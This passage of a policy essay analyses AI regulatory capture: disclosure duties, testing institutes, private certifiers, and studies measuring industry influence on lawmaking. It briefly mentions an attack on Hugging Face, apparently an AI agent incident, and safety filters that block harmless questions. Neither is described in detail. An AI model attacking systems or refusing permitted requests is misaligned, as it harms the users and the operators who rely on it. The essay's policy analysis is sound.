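The model also gives a reason to let the company decide. If the company set the rule itself, it would always choose a strictness 0.1 too low, for an average squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.031 when the regulator decides after listening to the company. But all of the company's errors would be on the lax side, and in the model laxity is no worse than excessive strictness, which is hard to accept when the danger is a catastrophe. The company also does better only if its bias is small. With a bias of 0.3, the error would be 0.09, slightly worse than if the regulator had ignored the company, so a regulator unsure of the bias would be taking a large gamble by letting the company decide.

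Evidence that officials can verify would be better still. If the company had to hand over test results that revealed *x*, the regulator could set the right strictness and the error would fall to zero.

### Remedies for the gap in knowledge

A public testing institute gives officials information that does not depend on a company's honesty. It can also help them judge what companies tell them, an ability von Knebel considers crucial to a regulator's bargaining power. Britain's institute shows that this is feasible. Such an institute still needs access to models before release and salaries high enough to attract good staff, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it if it dislikes the results.

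Non-profits can also give policymakers some of this technical information. On 30 September the president of METR, a non-profit that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, told a Senate subcommittee about the attack. He said in Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that it was critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done. But METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and computing credits, so its independent knowledge still depends partly on the companies' consent.

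Disclosure duties address that dependence more directly. Casper and colleagues argue that regulation should first help people identify and study risks, because waiting for strong evidence before requiring any transparency makes that evidence harder to get. A deadline such as California's 15 days might have revealed the Medicare breach much sooner, but only if the law covered breaches in which nobody was hurt. The clock should also start early enough to give companies a reason to look for incidents, because if it starts only when a company is certain, the company benefits from monitoring slowly.

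The law would also have to say what companies must publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to release as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, argues this would let other scientists check the evaluators and make it harder for companies to hire friendly ones. It would also let companies copy each other's safety methods.

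Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) in effect objects that some information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The objection is sound for details such as how to train a model faster. It is less convincing for the amount of computing power a company uses for safety, which would be more useful to the public than to a hacker. An official or a judge could read the full text and rule on disputed redactions, which would protect real secrets without letting the company under review decide what counts as one.

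Conflict-of-interest rules help officials judge how an adviser may be biased. Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. A later note disclosed that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs, was among those with undisclosed ties. She went on to help lead California's expert group, which recommended transparency and independent evaluation. Financial interests therefore do not always produce advice that suits industry, but readers should still know about them.

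Strict bans on moving between government and industry would have greater drawbacks. Von Knebel cites evidence that some commissioners became friendlier to industry in their last year before taking an industry job, but also studies finding that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were unusually tough. A long waiting period might prevent some favours, but it would also discourage engineers from joining a public institute.

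Public money could help other affected groups use what companies disclose. The Canada Energy Regulator pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and take part in hearings. A similar fund for AI could let a union hire someone to test hiring software, or let a patients' group comment on a technical standard. The money would not give these groups access to company logs, so it would work best alongside disclosure duties. Officials could also copy Peru's communications and energy regulators, which publish a table explaining why they accepted or rejected each comment. This would make it easier to see whether officials had considered the comments.

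### The case for private governance

Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough to frontier AI. He proposes that government authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check that companies meet them. An AI company that chose to join one and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, under government supervision.

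The plan has advantages. Private bodies could pay higher salaries than a ministry and change a technical test without waiting for a legislature. They could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly. Ball would have them examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, whereas rules for individual models soon fall out of date.

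Competition between certifiers could also reward leniency. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill raised the same objection to letting companies choose and pay their evaluators. Von Knebel gives two warnings from other industries. American rules helped to create an oligopoly of credit rating agencies, which contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. Boeing won the right to certify much of its own work, and critical faults in the 737 MAX went unnoticed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The Boeing comparison is also imperfect, because his certifiers would be separate from the companies they check.

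The scheme's protection from lawsuits is another drawback. Victims who sue can force a company to hand over internal documents, so shielding it from some claims would also remove a source of information. And because the scheme is voluntary, the companies that most need supervision might stay out and accept the risk of being sued.

Private governance would move much of the work away from officials, but they would still have to decide which certifiers were good enough and withdraw permission from those that were not. To do that, the government would need its own experts and access to the evidence behind each certificate.

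## Studies that measure industry influence across many cases

Individual cases can be used to argue that AI companies control policy, as when California dropped audits from SB 53, or that they don't, as when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. To avoid relying on selected examples, researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news articles and analysed thousands of comments sent to regulators. They have learned a good deal about the methods and arguments companies use, but much less about how far companies have changed the law.

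### Which methods companies use

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, shortly after the Bletchley summit and the Senate's closed forums. The experts included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

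The researchers showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These six came up most often.

| Method | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
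| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps the company | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |

The numbers count the interviews in which people treated a method as important. They do not measure how often companies used the method or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted people to name methods they would not have thought of on their own. The sample also excluded company staff. This kept the industry from describing its own influence, but those staff best knew what the companies were trying to achieve.

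The ranking is also dated. Donations and gifts came up as important in only four interviews, and Leading the Future launched its super PAC 18 months later. One expert had seen a sign of this in Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. The expert said many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

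The remarks about status are most relevant to chief executives. One expert said that elected officials may echo executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another thought that an executive, unnamed in the paper, had more say in many debates partly because they were outgoing and knew many people. If these experts are right, some of a chief executive's influence is unrelated to their knowledge of AI.

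Most of the experts feared industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. The experts were therefore more worried about what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture than about the barriers to entry that Stigler described.

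Most also did not think that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the United States had hardly any binding rules for such AI in early 2024. If companies mainly wanted to avoid regulation, they already had what they wanted, whether or not their influence was the reason.

### What news reports reveal

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for industry influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, such as lobbying, sponsoring research, retaliating against whistleblowers and moving to places with weaker laws. Two researchers separately marked the mechanisms in each article, then settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances.

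The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from those about regulation and capture that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the final talks on the EU's AI Act. To find them, the team searched Google News for Reuters stories and filtered the headlines for words such as "antitrust", "policy", "Musk" and "Meta". They then chose 181 that looked relevant and took a sample of those.

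The percentages in the table are shares of the articles in each set.

| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| People moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| Argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

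Across both sets, the most common group of mechanisms was influence over knowledge and public debate, which includes publicity campaigns, hype and playing down risks. Evasion of the law was the second most common. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 per cent of the articles and relied on contentious readings of them in 14 per cent, mostly in disputes over competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

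The lobbying figures show how much these results depend on the choice of articles. People who share articles about capture will naturally share some about lobbying. Reuters mentioned lobbying in only 3 per cent of the sampled stories, although AI companies spend millions of dollars on it every quarter. Lawsuits and fines usually make the news, but routine lobbying seldom does. Filtering headlines for "antitrust" also made the team more likely to find companies accused of breaking the law.

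The articles were also difficult to code. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. Discussion corrected some mistakes. For example, the team dropped one reader's label of economic coercion of the government for Mistral's partnership with a German defence start-up. But because the readers agreed so little at the start, a different pair might have settled on a different list.

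Even a perfect count of reported instances would be a poor measure of their effect. A failed attempt counts as much as one that changed a law, and a successful private meeting that no journalist heard about is left out. One of the 27 mechanisms is "government adopting industry framing", so a minister who complains about red tape can add to the total even if she held that opinion before she met anyone from an AI company.

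Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and cannot show what caused any regulatory outcome. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which their count does not justify, though other evidence might. A University of Edinburgh press release, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, also goes further than the evidence. It says that no causal link can be drawn between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, then adds that the one "certainly seems to hint at" the other. It also describes all 100 articles as coming from around the four events, although the team selected only the Reuters stories that way.

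The average number of mechanisms of industry influence per Reuters article rose from about two around the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits to about three around the Paris summit. Industry influence may have grown, but governments were also talking much more openly about deregulation by early 2025, so journalists had more of that talk to report.

### What companies argue

The experts worried in early 2024 about how companies were setting the agenda. They described companies arguing that regulation would mean losing the race with China, that lawmakers had to choose between safety and innovation, and that open-source models drive economic growth. One expert said that executives who oppose regulation like to claim that people who really understand AI are not afraid of it. Wei and colleagues do not mention existential risk in the part of their paper on agenda-setting.

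This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that extinction warnings were the industry's main way of setting the agenda. The interviews took place when those warnings were still prominent, and the experts could have complained about them. Some may have done so, since the paper reports only a selection of their remarks.

One AI ethics researcher said that companies focused attention on generating text and images, so that policing, military uses and surveillance were ignored. When their models were used in those areas, the researcher said, the companies treated the problem as somebody else's. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details because they have more data than anyone else and critics who argue on those terms tend to lose. Expertise can therefore help a company steer discussion away from whether it should sell the product at all.

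The news articles support the same conclusion. Birhane and colleagues sorted the arguments that companies and officials used to justify what industry wanted into 11 groups, none of which is about extinction. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape, threatens the national interest and harms competitiveness. This is weaker evidence than the interviews because the coders were looking for arguments that excuse capture, and they might not have recorded an executive who warned of catastrophe while asking for regulation.

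Yew and Judge (2025), both affiliated with a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies also use safety research to resist binding rules. In their account, companies say that tests of dangerous capabilities are rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But companies also say that the science of testing is too young to support detailed laws. Their proposed remedy is more research, and they continue to follow their own policies in the meantime.

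Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which the company called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should help develop them. Anthropic had also said that its own safety policy would not alter current uses of Claude, which suggests that the policy's promises required little of the company at first.

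The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because a test can reveal a danger without being good enough to prove that a model is safe. If a model helps a novice plan a biological attack in a test, the company has a reason to act, but a model that fails to help might still do so in a better-designed test. A legislature could account for this by requiring tests and letting an agency update the methods. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would have stopped the Commerce Department from writing standards for evaluators, which fits Yew and Judge's account, but Amodei's later support for mandatory tests fits it less well.

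Yew and Judge find a similar pattern in privacy. In 2021 Google told the EU that companies should prioritize techniques that let them train AI without seeing people's data. It added that these techniques would make it hard to show that the data met the AI Act's requirements. The techniques may well protect users, but they would also have made Google harder to inspect. Yew and Judge describe how companies could use such techniques to resist regulation and give examples, but they do not count how often this happens, so their paper cannot show how much regulation the tactic has prevented.

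Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for three reasons why AI is especially vulnerable to capture. The technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions exist in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington. They help explain why capture is a risk in each place, but they don't explain why California dropped its audits while the EU kept binding duties for the most powerful models.

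### Who gets heard

Counting speakers requires less judgement than coding their tactics. Leach writes that participants in the Senate's hearings on AI "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", although by one of her two counts industry representatives made up slightly less than half of participants.

The imbalance looks larger in the news. Birhane and colleagues cite Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden's 2023 analysis of 1,000 articles about AI, which found that journalists quoted companies far more than anyone else. None of the 25 most-quoted people and organisations came from civil society. In a 2024 analysis of the *New York Times*, 67 per cent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. The newspaper tended to present people from industry as experts and their critics as sceptics.

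These figures support the claim that industry gets a disproportionate share of attention, though some of the gap exists because reporters covering a new model call the company that made it. A quotation also does not show that the reporter or the reader agreed with the speaker, and some of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that parts of the press were very hostile to technology companies. The labels "expert" and "sceptic" may matter more than the totals, because they present some speakers as more credible than others.

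### What evidence reaches regulators

American agencies generally have to invite written comments before they issue a rule, and they publish most of what they receive. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to test the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates and attachments. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited, and checked samples of the results by hand.

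Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, about four in a comment of typical length. The table shows other commenters' citations relative to those of businesses for comments of the same length, so 2 means twice as many.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
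| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Difference from businesses not statistically significant.

Businesses mostly cited websites, which can be anything from a technical report to a company blog. Trade associations cited far more law than businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case. Companies divided the work similarly over SB 53, when trade associations registered opposition and the largest AI companies did not.

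The quality of the evidence is harder to judge. About 42 per cent of the research citations were to preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. Of the preprints cited, 44 per cent had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Preprints are normal in AI research, and businesses did not rely on them significantly more than other commenters did.

Self-citation was also common. Of all self-citations, 55 per cent came from 38 organisations, which included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. The paper's figures show that universities cited their own research most often, although its discussion says that businesses did. Of the research that universities cited, 40 per cent was their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of those citations were to preprints, compared with 39 per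 cent for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone. They go too far when they describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options, and businesses as advocates, who narrow it. They acknowledge that they did not examine what the citations were for, and a campaign group could cite thirty studies that all support the ban it already wanted.

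The figures do not refute the expertise claim either. Companies often do not publish what only they know, such as how often their safety filters block harmless questions, so there is nothing to cite. The category of businesses is also very broad, and its average may not be representative of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The sample also understates how many members of the public commented. Individuals wrote at least 8,300 of the short comments that the team removed. The duplicates included near-identical letters from people in the entertainment industry, who complained that AI companies had used their work without permission and were now competing with them. Such letters add little technical evidence, but an agency can learn from them which people expect to be worse off.

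### Why influence is hard to measure

A law can match a company's wishes without the company having caused it. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. Yew and Judge present this as an example of companies using the appeal of open source to secure lighter rules. But Mistral and other companies that publish their models also wanted an exemption, and some officials thought it would help European research. It is therefore unclear how much difference, if any, Google's request made.

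A simple success rate can overstate a company's influence. Suppose a company asks for ten changes to a bill and lawmakers make six of them, a success rate of 60 per cent. If lawmakers would have made five of those changes anyway, because the governor or a trade association also wanted them, the company gained only one. Calculating its influence requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

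Companies also choose their requests with the outcome in mind. A company that asks for ten small changes officials already favour will have a high success rate. Another might demand the repeal of a law and settle for a long delay, which would count as a failure even though the delay was worth far more than the ten small changes.

An agency's citation of a comment is also an unreliable sign of influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they had rejected, partly to show a court that they had considered them. Other research has found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. Large computer analyses of comments find weak links at best between what people request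 and what agencies adopt. For AI, many of the 40 proposals and requests have not yet led to a rule, so there is no outcome to compare.

Agenda-setting is even harder to trace because so much of it happens in private, which is why Wei and colleagues chose interviews. OpenAI's 2022 White Paper on the AI Act became public only because journalists obtained it from the European Commission, nine months after the company sent it. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so a similar paper sent to a senator's office can stay secret unless it is leaked, as Anthropic's draft bill was.

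Even facts that become public can be ambiguous. One expert told Wei and colleagues that Chuck Schumer's top aide had gone to work for Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The aide may have helped arrange that, but if one of the two was Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, the senators might well have invited him anyway.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing dated drafts of a law with dated requests from everyone who wanted to change it, including the requests that failed. They could also compare two states with similar bills, if companies lobbied hard in only one. California and New York would not work, because companies pressed for changes in both and New York copied parts of California's law. Neither method would detect proposals that legislators dropped before writing anything down. To find those, researchers would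 have to ask legislative staff which ideas they gave up, when, and whose opposition they expected.
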